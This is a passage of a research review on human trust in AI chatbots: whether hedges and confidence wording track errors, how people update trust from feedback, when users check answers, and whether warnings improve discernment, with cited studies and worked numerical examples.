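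The last column of the table shows the results when Steyvers and colleagues kept only the ratings where the explanation's wording happened to match the model's confidence. People's ranking improved for all three models, closing between a third and two-thirds of the gap with the model's own ranking. At least that much of the original gap seems to have arisen because the explanations left out information in the model's probabilities. These figures are somewhat generous because the researchers chose the cutoffs between "not sure" and "sure" that gave the best results. Averaged over all the cutoffs they tried, the area for GPT-3.5 was 0.65, still above the 0.59 for ordinary explanations.

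In the multiple-choice experiments, participants also had to answer the questions themselves. Matching the AI's wording to its confidence helped them judge how accurate it was, but did not make their own answers more accurate. Knowing that an answer is doubtful helps only if a person has a better one or can find it. Participants gave the AI's answer 82% of the time. When they changed it, they were right 33% of the time, while the AI had been right on 39% of those questions.

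### Whether a chatbot's wording tracks its errors

Researchers need to know whether a chatbot's wording warned people about its errors before blaming them for missing those errors. The model's internal confidence is itself an imperfect guide to whether an answer is right. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) report that the area under the curve for models' confidence mostly falls between 0.70 and 0.85 on realistic factual questions. They simulated a model with an area of 0.71 that gets a quarter of its answers wrong. To cut its errors to 5% by withholding its least confident answers, it would also have to withhold 52% of its right ones.

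Models have also tended to answer without expressing uncertainty. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) cites a test in which ChatGPT answered incorrectly 67% of the time but used hedges, phrases such as "it's possible," in only 7.5% of its responses. Even if every hedge had been on a wrong answer, 64% of the unhedged answers would still have been wrong, so readers could not have avoided most of the errors by relying on the hedges. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) describes similar findings, including a 2023 study in which models reported an average confidence of 94% regardless of how good their explanations were.

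Models hedge when researchers ask them to, and the hedges give some information about which answers are wrong. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, compiled the probabilities that people attach to 115 phrases and used them to score answers from GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1. The scores predicted errors better than chance in seven of eight combinations of model and question set, and worse than chance in the eighth, GPT-4o's answers to school math problems. Part of the difficulty was that the models often used words like "possible" when they were much less uncertain than a person using the same words would be.

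*How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) reports a more favorable result: models' interpretations of probability words largely agree with human norms. Both findings can be true, because a model may give "likely" its usual meaning when asked about the word and still use it in answers that are nearly always right, or often wrong. For a user deciding what to believe, how often those answers are right matters more than how the model defines the word.

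Users could learn what a model's "probably" means, even if the model used the word unusually, as long as it did so consistently. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) tested 13 models for this consistency on 11 sets of questions. They asked each question several times and measured a model's confidence in a statement as the share of repeated answers that didn't contradict it. For each phrase, they then calculated the model's average confidence when using it. For GPT-5, predicting confidence from these averages gave a typical error of 0.11 on new questions of the same kind but 0.26 on other kinds. "Probably" may therefore indicate a different level of confidence in an answer about medicine than in one about history.

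Gemini 3.1 Pro seemed more consistent, with errors of 0.08 and 0.12. But its average confidence hardly varied from phrase to phrase, so its consistency resembles Joan's. For most models, the ranking of phrases also became much less stable when Liu and Cohan left out statements with no hedge. It seems a reader can learn more from whether a model hedges than from which hedge it uses.

Yona and colleagues want models to match their wording to their internal confidence, so that "I am confident" means the model would probably give the same answer again. This is easier than knowing the truth, and it would make hedges better reflect the model's uncertainty. But it would not warn users about errors that a model makes consistently, because the model would still state them confidently.

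### Whether people read the signal correctly

The clearest way to tell whether users are misreading an AI's hedges or the hedges are a poor guide to accuracy is to change which answers are hedged. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, did this with recordings of a puzzle game in which a person describes a piece and an AI, GPT-4.1, has to pick it out from 24 similar ones. The person can't see which piece the AI picks. 210 British participants read these exchanges, rated how likely the AI was to have picked the right piece, and said whether they would accept the move. The AI was right only 36% of the time.

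In the table, d' treats each group's average acceptance rates as one person's.

| What participants saw | Right moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's usual message | 79% | 78% | 0.02 |
| The message plus an exact description of the piece | 79% | 57% | 0.61 |
| The description, with hedges on about half of the wrong moves and no right ones | 74% | 36% | 0.98 |
| The description, with hedges where the AI itself reported most doubt | 60% | 50% | 0.25 |
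| The usual message and a view of the board | 65% | 30% | 0.90 |

People who saw the usual message could not tell right moves from wrong ones, and they probably had no way to, since the AI often just repeated their own vague descriptions. But they made a mistake in rating the average move as 78% likely to be right when they had so little evidence.

Hedges helped a lot when they were placed on wrong moves, but the researchers needed the answer key to place them there. When hedges were based on the AI's own reported doubt, they appeared on 29 wrong moves and 13 right ones, so 69% of the hedged moves were wrong, hardly more than the 64% of all moves. Participants reasonably took both sets of hedges as signs of doubt, rating the AI's apparent confidence at 59 out of 100 with the accurate hedges and 57 with the others, compared with 86 for descriptions without hedges. When a right move was hedged,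 acceptance fell from 87% to 49%.

Poelitz and colleagues conclude that badly placed hedges can do more harm than good. Their evidence of harm is weaker than this suggests, because the difference between the AI's own hedges and descriptions alone could be due to chance. Participants also failed to make full use of the accurate hedges, accepting 34% of the moves that carried them even though all of those moves were wrong. Nobody had told them how accurate the hedges were, so they may have been reasonably cautious about an unfamiliar signal.

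The same study gives a real example of good calibration with little discernment. In a larger set of 554 moves, 53% were right, but the probabilities GPT-4.1 assigned to its choices averaged 97%, for a calibration error of 0.44. Asking the model separately how likely each piece was to be correct reduced the error to 0.15, but the area under the curve stayed at about 0.65. These estimates had a Brier score of 0.253, slightly worse than the 0.249 that a constant estimate of 53% would have scored.

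As with GPT-4.1, the reported confidence of the newer models in the study, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, fell when instructions were vague but hardly fell when the board contained lookalike pieces, although lookalikes made all of them less accurate. The models tended to become confident in the wrong lookalike. Users who learned to rely on a model's low confidence on vague questions would get little warning of this kind of error.

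Showing people more detailed uncertainty information doesn't necessarily help. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 Americans GPT-4o mini's answers to eight medical questions, half of them wrong. Some participants saw an uncertainty score for the whole answer, some saw a score for each reasoning step, some saw uncertain words shaded in red, and the rest saw none of these. Average confidence in the AI was about 3.5 out of 5 in every group, and none of the displays made people's final answers more accurate. Shading words raised agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%.

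The uncertainty scores came from the AI and may have been poor, so the result doesn't establish that people ignore uncertainty information in general. The researchers also balanced the questions for both correctness and level of uncertainty. If high uncertainty was as common among right answers as among wrong ones, people were right to ignore the scores. Repeating the study with accurate scores, like the accurate hedges in the puzzle study, would show whether the problem was the displays or the scores.

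People can learn to correct for a misleading confidence score if they get feedback. In Li and Steyvers (2026), *Learning to Trust*, 200 people completed 50 trials in which they saw an AI's confidence score, judged whether the AI was right, and immediately found out whether it was. The score was the only useful clue. Participants with a systematically overconfident AI improved from 55% correct judgments in the first ten trials to 87% in the last ten, and those with an underconfident AI improved from 62% to 88%. When high confidence meant that the AI was probably wrong, performance rose from 42% to 69%, but 44% of participants never properly learned the pattern.

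This suggests that users could adjust to a chatbot that always sounds too sure, provided it sounds less sure when it is wrong. But the experiment made this adjustment unusually easy, because its confidence scores separated right answers from wrong ones with a d' of 4. For real models, Yona and colleagues report areas under the ROC curve of 0.70 to 0.85, which correspond to a d' of about 0.7 to 1.5. Chatbot users also often never find out whether an answer was right.

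## Whether trust changes when reliability changes

A person's confidence in an AI can match its accuracy for a bad reason. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2021) describes a user who trusts a model because of its polished interface. A large budget tends to pay for both a better interface and a better model, so this user will often be right. But if the developer made the model worse without changing the interface, the user would trust the model as much as before.

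Jacovi and colleagues count trust as warranted only if the model's trustworthiness causes it. They define trustworthiness as the ability to keep a particular "contract," such as giving correct answers or protecting private data. Distrust is likewise warranted if the model's failings cause it.

Researchers can use this definition to test people's trust in a model. They measure trust, change how trustworthy the model is (perhaps by impairing it), and measure trust again. The size of the change in trust indicates how much of the trust was warranted.

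The test needs a comparison group whose model stays the same, because trust can change for other reasons. In *How Probing for Problems and Bias Affects Perceptions of AI Chatbot Trustworthiness*, Tolsdorf, Luo and colleagues (2026) asked 254 Americans to look for faulty or unfair responses from a chatbot. Afterward, participants rated the chatbot as more trustworthy, whether or not they had found any. Higher trust makes some sense for people who expected problems and found none, but it is harder to justify for those who found them.

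### The slope test

One way to apply the idea is to give people a chatbot that is right 90% of the time on one topic and 60% on another. They see its answers on both topics, learn after each one whether it was right, and finally estimate its accuracy on each topic. Their responsiveness is the slope:

slope = (estimate for the better topic − estimate for the worse topic) / (accuracy on the better topic − accuracy on the worse topic)

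This is the ratio that gave Ruth a resolution of 0.6 and Colin a resolution of zero. Here are four more invented people.

| | Estimate for the 90% topic | Estimate for the 60% topic | Average error | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nadia | 85% | 60% | −2.5 points | 0.83 |
| Grace | 55% | 30% | −32.5 points | 0.83 |
| Owen | 40% | 38% | −36 points | 0.07 |
| Hal | 90% | 88% | +14 points | 0.07 |

The average error shows bias, and the slope shows responsiveness. Grace and Owen would express equal doubt in a poll, but Grace has noticed which topic the chatbot is good at. If she raised her estimates for both topics by about 30 points, they would be nearly perfect. The same correction would leave Owen with an estimate of about 70% for both. Hal is as unresponsive as Owen, although he would express high trust in a poll.

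### Trials, feedback and order

Seeing only a few answers can mislead people about the AI's accuracy. With ten answers on each topic, the observed difference in accuracy has a standard error of 18 points around the true difference of 30, and about one person in twelve will see no difference or a difference in the wrong direction. With 50 answers on each, the standard error falls to 8 points. Researchers can also fix the number of right answers, so that everyone sees exactly nine out of ten on one topic and six out of ten on the other.

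Even a perfectly rational person would have a slope below 1 after a short run, because new evidence has to compete with what they expected beforehand. A standard formula for this is:

estimate = (S × starting expectation + right answers seen) / (S + all answers seen)

S is the number of answers that carry as much weight as the starting expectation. Suppose someone expects 70% accuracy on both topics and S is 10. After ten answers on each topic, they should estimate 80% and 65%, a slope of 0.5. After 50 on each, they should estimate 87% and 62%, a slope of 0.83. A slope of 0.5 after ten answers therefore doesn't indicate stubbornness. Without feedback, they can't tell which answers are right, so both estimates stay at 70% and the slope is zero.

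*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) compared people with this kind of benchmark. In the experiment, 240 people used one simulated AI for grammar, travel planning and questions about images, with a different fixed accuracy for each task. They saw ten answers per task. After each answer, they learned whether it was right and reported how accurate they expected the AI to be. On average, their beliefs moved in the right direction but only about half as far as the formula prescribes. For someone whose ideal slope is 0.5, that would mean an actual slope of roughly 0.25.

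Beliefs also carried over between tasks. For every 10 points higher someone's belief was at the end of one task, their starting belief for the next was 3 to 4 points higher. Some carry-over seems sensible, since an AI's skill at grammar is some evidence about its skill at planning a trip, though Biswas and colleagues say rational users would reset their beliefs. Even sensible carry-over brings the two estimates closer together, which makes the slope smaller.

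If everyone starts with the better topic, a participant who simply grows more suspicious during the session will appear to have noticed the drop in accuracy. Researchers can avoid this by giving half the participants the worse topic first. People also tend to give extra weight to the latest outcome, so a few errors at the end of a topic can lower their estimate more than the same errors at the beginning.

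It is hard to recognize an unresponsive person from one trial to the next. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026), a reanalysis of the same experiment by the same researchers, found that 67% of reported beliefs did not change after feedback. Among those that did change, the slope against the formula was 0.95, compared with 0.49 overall. People may have usually ignored the feedback and occasionally taken full account of it, but rounding could produce a similar pattern. If someone believes the AI is right 80% of the time and S is 10, one more right answer should raise that belief to 82%, and one wrong answer should lower it to 73%. A person who reports only multiples of ten would round these to 80% and 70%, so the first belief would appear unchanged. The slope test is less vulnerable to rounding because it compares beliefs formed over whole topics.

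### Early experiments on seeing a system err

The best-known early evidence, from *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), concerns statistical forecasts. Participants chose whether their own forecasts or a statistical model's would determine their bonus. The task was to predict how well business students had done, using data from the students' applications. Before choosing, some participants saw how the model's forecasts had turned out, some saw how their own had, some saw both and some saw neither. Other versions used airline traffic instead of students, or another person's forecasts instead of the participant's own.

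In all four studies that varied whether people saw the model's forecasts, those who had seen them, and therefore the model's mistakes, were less likely to choose it. The human forecasters' errors were 15% to 29% larger than the model's in forecasts about students and nearly twice as large in forecasts of airline traffic. Participants who saw both the human and the model forecasts were among the least likely to choose the model, even though 83% of them saw it do better.

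These people did respond to evidence about the model. In the first study, people who had seen no forecasts rated their confidence in the model at 3.04 out of 5 and in themselves at 2.70. Among those who had seen both the model's performance and their own, the ratings were 2.63 and 2.66. The model's mistakes lowered their confidence in it, while their own larger mistakes had little effect on their confidence in themselves. Since the model was equally accurate in every group, the experiment can't show whether people would have lost less confidence in a better model.

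Beliefs about accuracy may not be the whole explanation either. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016), by the same researchers, found that people would use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts even slightly.

*Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) distinguishes the accuracy a developer states from the accuracy a user observes. In the first experiment, 1,994 people predicted whether speed daters would want to meet again, saw a model's prediction and could then change their own. Different groups read that the model had been right 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of the time in earlier tests, or read nothing about its accuracy. Halfway through, everyone learned that the model had been right on 80% of the cases so far.

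The stated figure explained about 6% of the variation in how often people switched to the model's prediction before this feedback, and about 1.4% afterward. In a later experiment with 1,042 people, the model was right 55%, 80% or 100% of the time in the first half, and people who had seen a more accurate model followed it more in the second half. People therefore responded to both stated and observed accuracy, and seeing how the model performed weakened the effect of the developer's claim. *When Confidence Meets Accuracy* (Rechkemmer and Yin, 2022) found that stated and observed accuracy generally affected people's willingness to follow a model more than its confidence in each prediction did.

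### Learning whether to trust a language model

A language model can argue for its answers, which might make it easier for people to ignore its track record. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* In their third experiment, students answered 30 reasoning questions, and some of the students then discussed five of the questions with GPT-4.5. The researchers instructed the model to argue for the right answer in all of the first four conversations or in none of them. In the fifth, it always argued against a correct answer the student had given. Students were, on average, 95% sure of these answers. The table shows how many students the model persuaded in the fifth conversation.

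| The model's first four answers | Students who learned the right answer each time | Students who got no feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All right | 67% | 38% |
| All wrong | 21% | 48% |

Students who got feedback relied more on the model when its record was better. Among students who got no feedback, the model with the worse record was slightly more persuasive, though that difference could easily be due to chance. The feedback also seems to have done some harm, because students who knew that the model had always been right were more likely to give up a correct answer than students who talked to an equally accurate model but got no feedback.

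The students without feedback had very little evidence of how reliable the model was. By design, it agreed with two of their first four answers whether it was always right or always wrong, so they couldn't judge it by how often it agreed with them. They could partly tell its good arguments from its bad ones. When it disagreed with them in those early conversations, they switched to its answer 81% of the time if it was right and 48% if it was wrong. But they don't seem to have used this ability to judge the model itself.

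In an earlier experiment without feedback, students' opinions of the model also reflected its reliability more than their behavior did. On a seven-point scale of how often the model had been wrong, they gave an average of 3.0 to a model that had been right four times and 4.0 to one that had been wrong four times. But the two models were about equally persuasive in the last conversation, at 90% and 89%. That conversation was about a question the students had been very unsure of, so they may have followed an adviser they doubted because they had nothing better to go on. A slope test based only on the students' ratings would have overstated how much the model's reliability affected their decisions.

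Jones and colleagues then compared GPT-5 with human advisers and gave everyone feedback. In the last conversation, GPT-5 persuaded 90% of people if all of its earlier advice had been right and 55% if half of it had been. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%. Like the people in Dietvorst's experiments, participants seem to have reacted more strongly to the machine's record than to a person's. But they started out relying on GPT-5 much more, so even with a mixed record it was no less persuasive than the human advisers.

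Gor and colleagues studied trivia players who got feedback after every question and had strong reasons to use it. An AI teammate's recent accuracy was the best predictor of whether players muted it, and they muted up to 30% more on subjects that were hard for the AI systems, such as music and spatial reasoning. Most muting came too late. The 18% of decisions that came too early were early by almost ten questions in a round of 20, so the players lost a lot of the AI's help.

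Learning from feedback doesn't always take long. In Li and Steyvers's experiment on misleading confidence scores, fewer than 15% of participants failed to learn within 50 trials in every group except the one where high confidence meant a wrong answer. But many users will never get prompt, clear feedback on 50 of an AI's answers.

### When users rarely find out

Jones and colleagues list several reasons why feedback is scarce in ordinary use. People mostly ask chatbots about things they don't already know, so they have trouble noticing errors. The results of advice about money or diet may take years to appear. A failed job application has many possible causes besides the chatbot's advice, and some questions about history or politics are never settled.

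Scarce feedback slows learning, but uneven feedback can lead people to trust the chatbot more where it is less accurate. Suppose users notice every error on the topic where the chatbot is 90% accurate, because a bad recipe spoils dinner, but only one error in ten on the topic where it is 60% accurate. If they assume all the other answers were right, the chatbot will seem 90% accurate on the first topic and 96% accurate on the second. Their slope will be −0.2, even though they took into account every error they could see.

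Doubt can also keep people from seeing evidence that might change their minds. Someone who gives up on a chatbot after two bad answers will never see it improve. This is one reason the gap in trust between users and non-users could persist even if chatbots became much more accurate. Confident users, by contrast, keep seeing answers and will discover that some are wrong.

### When the model changes first

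A person can learn how reliable a model is and then lose access to it. For example, Jones and colleagues had to use GPT-5 in their last experiment because OpenAI had retired GPT-4.5.

The formula for updating beliefs shows how long an old impression can last. Suppose the person who expected 70% accuracy now estimates 62% after 50 answers on the worse topic, and a new version then raises accuracy on that topic from 60% to 90%. If they don't know about the change and keep counting every answer equally, their estimate will be only 69% after another 20 answers. If they knew and started again from 70%, it would be 83%. High estimates can also persist, since if accuracy on the better topic fell from 90% to 60%, their estimate would still be 80% after 20 more answers.

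These figures assume that the person finds out whether every answer is right. Someone who finds out for only one answer in ten would need to ask 200 questions to find out for 20. The model may change again in that time, since the BBC's two audits suggest that chatbots can improve noticeably within six months.

Giving extra weight to recent answers helps when a system keeps changing, though it looks like a bias when the system is stable. Someone who counted only the last 20 answers would estimate that the improved version is right about 90% of the time, give or take 7 percentage points for chance.

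The second half of the experiment by Yin and colleagues shows a lag of this kind. All the models made the same predictions in that half and were right 80% of the time, but people still followed a model more if it had been more accurate in the first half. They received no further feedback, so they had no good way to discover that the difference in accuracy had disappeared.

Experiments that replace a language model midway are harder to find than experiments with a fixed one. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025), which is about systems that learn from users' feedback, summarizes some related work on updates. Zhang and colleagues found that users often kept trusting a system after an update made it worse. Pareek and colleagues found that simply telling users about an update can help repair trust after failures. A notice gives people a reason to treat their old impressions as out of date, but they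 can't know from the notice alone whether the new version is better. The psychologist Robert Hoffman, whom Jacovi and colleagues quote, says that after every software upgrade his trust in many of his word processor's functions becomes "tentative and skeptical." That level of trust seems about right for someone who knows only that the software has changed.

### Whether unresponsive doubt can be reasonable

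Owen, who estimated 40% and 38%, might reply that he has no way of knowing when a chatbot is right. If that is true, a rational person in his position would also produce a slope near zero, because the formula leaves estimates unchanged without feedback. The students to whom Jones and colleagues gave no feedback were in nearly this position. A flat slope is evidence of cynicism only if the person had evidence of a difference in reliability and disregarded it.

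However, this argument justifies only Owen's refusal to change his level of trust, not the level he started with. Hal could use it to keep believing that the chatbot is right about 90% of the time on everything. If neither can observe the chatbot's reliability, each needs another reason for his starting level, such as experience with similar products or a published audit.

Audits also weaken the reply, because they let a person learn about reliability without checking any answers. Participants in Yin's experiments responded to a stated accuracy figure before they had seen any results. Owen may have good reasons to discount a particular figure, such as the company choosing easy questions or the test using a version that no longer exists. But if he rejects every figure, including recent ones from auditors he considers fair, he can't blame a lack of information.

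Researchers can test his reply by asking for his estimates before he has any information, again after he reads an independent audit of both topics, and again after he sees the chatbot's answers marked right or wrong. If he only lacked information, his slope should rise after the audit or after the marked answers. If it doesn't, they can ask him how many of the marked answers were right on each topic. Someone who doesn't remember may not have been paying attention. Someone who correctly recalls 45 out of 50 on one topic and 30 out of 50 on the other, and still expects about 40% on both, has doubts that the chatbot's record does not affect.

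## Whether doubt leads people to check

A researcher can show Owen which of a chatbot's answers were right, but at home he would have to check them himself. A skeptic who doubts an answer has a reason to look it up, while a cynic dismisses it or stops paying attention. Observing whether people check is therefore a promising way to tell skeptics from cynics, but people can also have good reasons not to check.

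### Doubters who check and doubters who don't

In late 2022, Park and colleagues interviewed 40 Australians for *Exploring responses to mainstream news among heavy and non news users*. Half were heavy users, who followed mainstream news more than once a day, and half were non-users, who followed it less than once a month or never. The two groups were about equally distrustful of news in general, with ten heavy users and nine non-users saying they distrusted it, but they differed much more in what they did about it.

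Some heavy users were "pragmatic sceptics" who held off judging a story until they had compared it with other sources. Others relied on a few outlets they trusted. A third group, the "generalised cynics," thought news organizations pushed an agenda but kept reading. One woman used a TV channel's news app because it was easy, although she doubted its accuracy and didn't necessarily check its stories.

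The non-users also varied. Some had given up news because it was too negative, but still researched subjects on official websites when they needed to. Others had given up out of cynicism and relied on family, friends or local Facebook pages. A researcher who treated giving up the news as a sign of cynicism would misclassify the first group.

The paper is inconsistent about whether generalized cynics check stories. Its summary lists their attitude among those that tend to lead to checking, but its results describe them as becoming cynical instead of checking. Participants could hold more than one attitude, so some generalized cynics probably do check stories. Park and colleagues also define mistrust partly by the checking it produces, so the link between skepticism and checking is partly true by definition.

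### When checking is worth the effort

Checking an answer is worthwhile when the chance of an error, multiplied by the loss it would cause, is greater than the value of the money, time and effort spent on checking. Suppose an answer has a 10% chance of being wrong and checking it would take $2 worth of time and effort. If acting on a wrong answer would lead to a $50 loss, the expected loss is $5, so the answer is worth checking. If the loss would be only $10, the expected loss is $1, and a rational person would accept the answer without checking.

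This assumes that checking would reveal every error. If checking revealed only 30% of errors, it would save an average of 1.5 in the first case, which is less than it costs.

The rule also applies only if the person would otherwise accept the answer. Someone who would otherwise reject it benefits from checking only if the answer turns out to be right. In the next table, using a right answer has a value of 10, using a wrong one has a value of −50, and checking has a value of −2 and always reveals whether the answer is right.

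| Believed chance of error | Accept without checking | Reject without checking | Check first | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 8.8 | 0 | 7.8 | Accept |
| 10% | 4 | 0 | 7 | Check |
| 50% | −20 | 0 | 3 | Check |
| 90% | −44 | 0 | −1 | Reject |

With these figures, checking is the best choice for anyone who thinks the chance of error is between 4% and 80%. More doubt leads to more checking only up to a point, because someone nearly sure that an answer is wrong has little to gain from looking it up. Such a person may look like a cynic but be acting sensibly on a mistaken belief. A researcher could tell the two apart by making checking nearly effortless and seeing whether the person looks at the evidence and changes their mind.

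The reasons people give for not checking match the parts of this rule. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a May 2025 survey that asked Americans whether they check what AI tells them, and why. Of the 890 people who gave a relevant answer, 75% said they checked at least sometimes and 24% said rarely or never. Some didn't check because they used AI only for entertainment or other unimportant things (a small loss). Others said that checking would use up the time AI was meant to save (high effort) or that they trusted the answers (a low chance of error).

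Their estimates of that chance could still be poor. Some people had stopped checking after finding the answers accurate for a while, which is reasonable. Others trusted AI because it has access to the whole internet, which includes plenty of false information.

### Who clicks on the sources

In the Reuters Institute's 2025 survey of six countries, 33% of people who had recently seen AI answers in search results said they always or often clicked through to the sources, 37% said they sometimes did, and 28% said they rarely or never did. Among those who trusted the answers, 46% said they always or often clicked, compared with 20% of those who distrusted them. This suggests that doubt is not the main reason people click.

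The institute offers two explanations. People may click to learn more about a subject rather than to test the answer. Or checking may build trust, because people who click see that the sources support the AI's answers.

There are at least two other possibilities. People who distrust AI answers may ignore them altogether, as in the bottom row of the table, or they may check them by scrolling down to the ordinary search results. A question about the AI answer's own links would not count that kind of checking.

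In the institute's 2026 survey, people who clicked through to news sources from chatbots, search engines or social media most often said they wanted more detail. But chatbot users gave this reason less often (51%, compared with 59% for search and 60% for social media), and they were more likely to say they wanted to verify the news or find out about its source. This suggests that chatbot users click out of doubt more often than the others, although the question covered only people who click.

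In the same survey, 4% of people across 27 countries said they always or often click through to news sources from chatbots, compared with 19% for search engines and 17% for social media. These are percentages of everyone surveyed, including people who never use the product for news. Only 9% used chatbots for news, so about 44% of those users (4 out of 9) said they regularly click through, though rounding means the true share could be anywhere from 37% to 53%. The 4% therefore mostly reflects how few people get news from chatbots, and it doesn't mean that 96% of chatbot users accept the news without looking at the source.

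### What tracked browsing shows

Browsing records suggest that people click on links much less often than they say they do. For Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025), 900 American adults let researchers track their browsing for a month. They clicked on a link in an AI summary in 1% of their visits to pages with such a summary.

This 1% is a share of visits, while the Reuters Institute's 33% is a share of people, so the two aren't directly comparable. But suppose everyone sees the same number of summaries, a third of people click on one summary in ten, and nobody else ever clicks. Clicks would then occur in about 3% of visits, three times what Pew found, even though one in ten isn't really "often." The Reuters Institute calls its survey results broadly in line with web tracking, which seems to overstate the agreement. Some respondents may have been thinking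 of the ordinary results, which people clicked on in another 8% of visits to pages with a summary.

People clicked on ordinary results in 15% of visits when there was no AI summary, nearly twice as often as when there was one. The summaries may have satisfied people who would otherwise have clicked, but the searches were also different. Google showed a summary for 8% of searches of one or two words and 53% of those with ten or more. Someone who types only the name of a shop probably wants to visit its website, whether or not there is a summary.

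In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) recorded people's browsing, their trust in a chatbot's answers, and whether those answers were right. Browsing records alone don't show the last two. The 199 participants each got six multiple-choice questions, along with the chatbot's answers, which were right on three questions and wrong on the other three. Participants could consult any other source, and a button opened a Google search for the question. A browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

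Most participants either always checked or never did. Eighty-two visited websites other than AI tools on all six questions, and 63 did so on none. Whether the chatbot was right had no measurable effect on whether they checked. Always checking is reasonable when half of the answers are wrong and a search takes one click, but it doesn't show that people can tell which answers need checking.

In an experiment by Yazan and colleagues, participants who trusted chatbots less were more likely to visit other websites, whereas the Reuters Institute's survey found the opposite. Much of the disagreement may come from what each study counted. Only 1% of the non-AI pages that participants visited in the experiment came from links the chatbot supplied, so a study that counted only clicks on those links would have missed nearly all of the checking. However, Yazan and colleagues measured trust at the end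 of the experiment, so some participants may have trusted chatbots less because they had checked and found errors.

People's own accounts differed from the records here too, but in the other direction. When asked how they had decided whether to trust the chatbot, only 33 described always checking, although 82 had visited other websites on every question. They weren't asked how often they checked, so some who always did may not have mentioned it.

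People who checked more non-AI websites were no more accurate, probably because Yazan and colleagues had chosen questions on which sources conflict. One question was which country has the most forest per person. The chatbot wrongly answered French Guiana, which has more forest per person than any country but is a French territory. Someone who checked carelessly could find support for that answer.

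People who consulted more AI sources were more accurate overall. But individuals were no more accurate on questions where they consulted more AI sources than usual, so the difference may reflect the kind of person who consults more of them. The experiment probably overstates how much people check at home, since participants knew the extension was recording them and many others dropped out when asked to install it.

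### Accepting errors for convenience

Two interview studies describe how people who get news from chatbots decide what to check. CJR's *AI Versus Accuracy?* (2026) reports on one from Northwestern University, in which all 20 participants preferred asking an AI to going directly to a news publisher. They knew the answers were imperfect but thought the convenience was worth it for most purposes. They still used established news outlets for in-depth research and important stories.

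For the other study, *Where Information Comes From*, the Center for News, Technology & Innovation (CNTI) interviewed 53 people in the United States and India. The interviewees tended to check answers that contradicted what they already believed or would have serious consequences if wrong. Well over half remembered getting inaccurate information from a chatbot, but this hadn't discouraged them from using one.

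A user should check an answer when the expected harm from leaving it unchecked outweighs the burden of checking, so odd-looking answers and high stakes are both good reasons to check. Suppose 10 of a chatbot's 100 answers are wrong. Ten answers look odd to the user, and 4 of those are wrong, while the other 90 include 6 errors. An odd-looking answer therefore has a 40% chance of being wrong, compared with about 7% for the rest. If an error is 5 times as bad as having to do a check, the user should check only the odd-looking answers. If it is 25 times as bad, the user should check all of them. Someone who checked only the odd-looking answers would miss 6 of the 10 errors, however high the stakes.

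Many participants also treated the presence of sources as a substitute for checking them. One person in the CNTI study said there was no need to check because "you can always double check if you want to." In the Northwestern study, according to CJR, some participants reasoned that if they trusted CNN, they could trust an AI that cited it. That reasoning holds only if the AI reported CNN correctly, and the EBU's journalists found significant sourcing problems in 31% of chatbot answers.

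When people in the CNTI study did check, they most often compared two chatbots' answers. That helps if the chatbots make different mistakes, but both may have relied on the same misleading article. Both studies interviewed people who already used AI, so they can't show whether people who avoid chatbots would check the answers if they had to use one.

### Looking for faults and not finding them

Checking can also leave people with more trust than their evidence supports. Tolsdorf and colleagues asked people to look for a chatbot's faults. Those who came to trust it more had often not found the problems they expected. Their 551 conversations with it were mostly about subjects related to their everyday use.

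According to the University of Maryland's *Rethinking the “Charisma Trap” in Human-AI Interaction*, many participants treated a session of trick questions as an audit and took the absence of obvious faults as a sign that the AI was reliable. They tended to look for obvious problems, such as political favoritism or instructions for illegal acts, and lacked good ways to find subtler ones, such as implicit bias.

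A failed search for flaws should raise someone's trust more when the search was more likely to find any that existed. Suppose a participant thinks there is a 50% chance that the chatbot has a certain serious bias. If their questions would reveal the bias 90% of the time, finding nothing should lower that estimate to about 9%. If the questions would reveal it only 20% of the time, the estimate should fall only to about 44%.

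Participants who trusted the chatbot more at the start were less likely to report problems. They may have searched less thoroughly, or seen the same faults and excused them more readily. To find out which, researchers could have independent judges mark the faulty replies in each conversation, then compare how many each participant elicited with how many they reported.

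## Whether warnings and training improve discernment or only add doubt

People who look for a chatbot's faults and miss them may end up trusting it too much. A disclaimer under each answer or a lesson about AI might protect them, but it might also make them reject more answers overall, including correct ones.

Suppose Anna accepts 80% of a chatbot's right answers and 30% of its wrong ones. After reading a warning that chatbots make things up, she accepts 63% of the right answers and 15% of the wrong ones. She has become more reluctant to accept any answer, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A researcher who tested her only on wrong answers would report that the warning had halved her errors. The table compares this warning with a lesson that teaches her to recognize errors without making her doubt right answers.

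| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Mistakes per 100 answers if 90 are right | Mistakes per 100 answers if 20 are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 80% | 30% | 21 | 28 |
| After the warning | 63% | 15% | 35 | 19 |
| After the lesson | 80% | 15% | 20 | 16 |

The warning and the lesson look identical in a test that uses only wrong answers. The warning raises Anna's mistakes from 21 to 35 when the chatbot is right 90% of the time, but it helps her when the chatbot is right only 20% of the time, because most of the answers she newly rejects are then wrong.

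### Fact-checks, tips and news about misinformation

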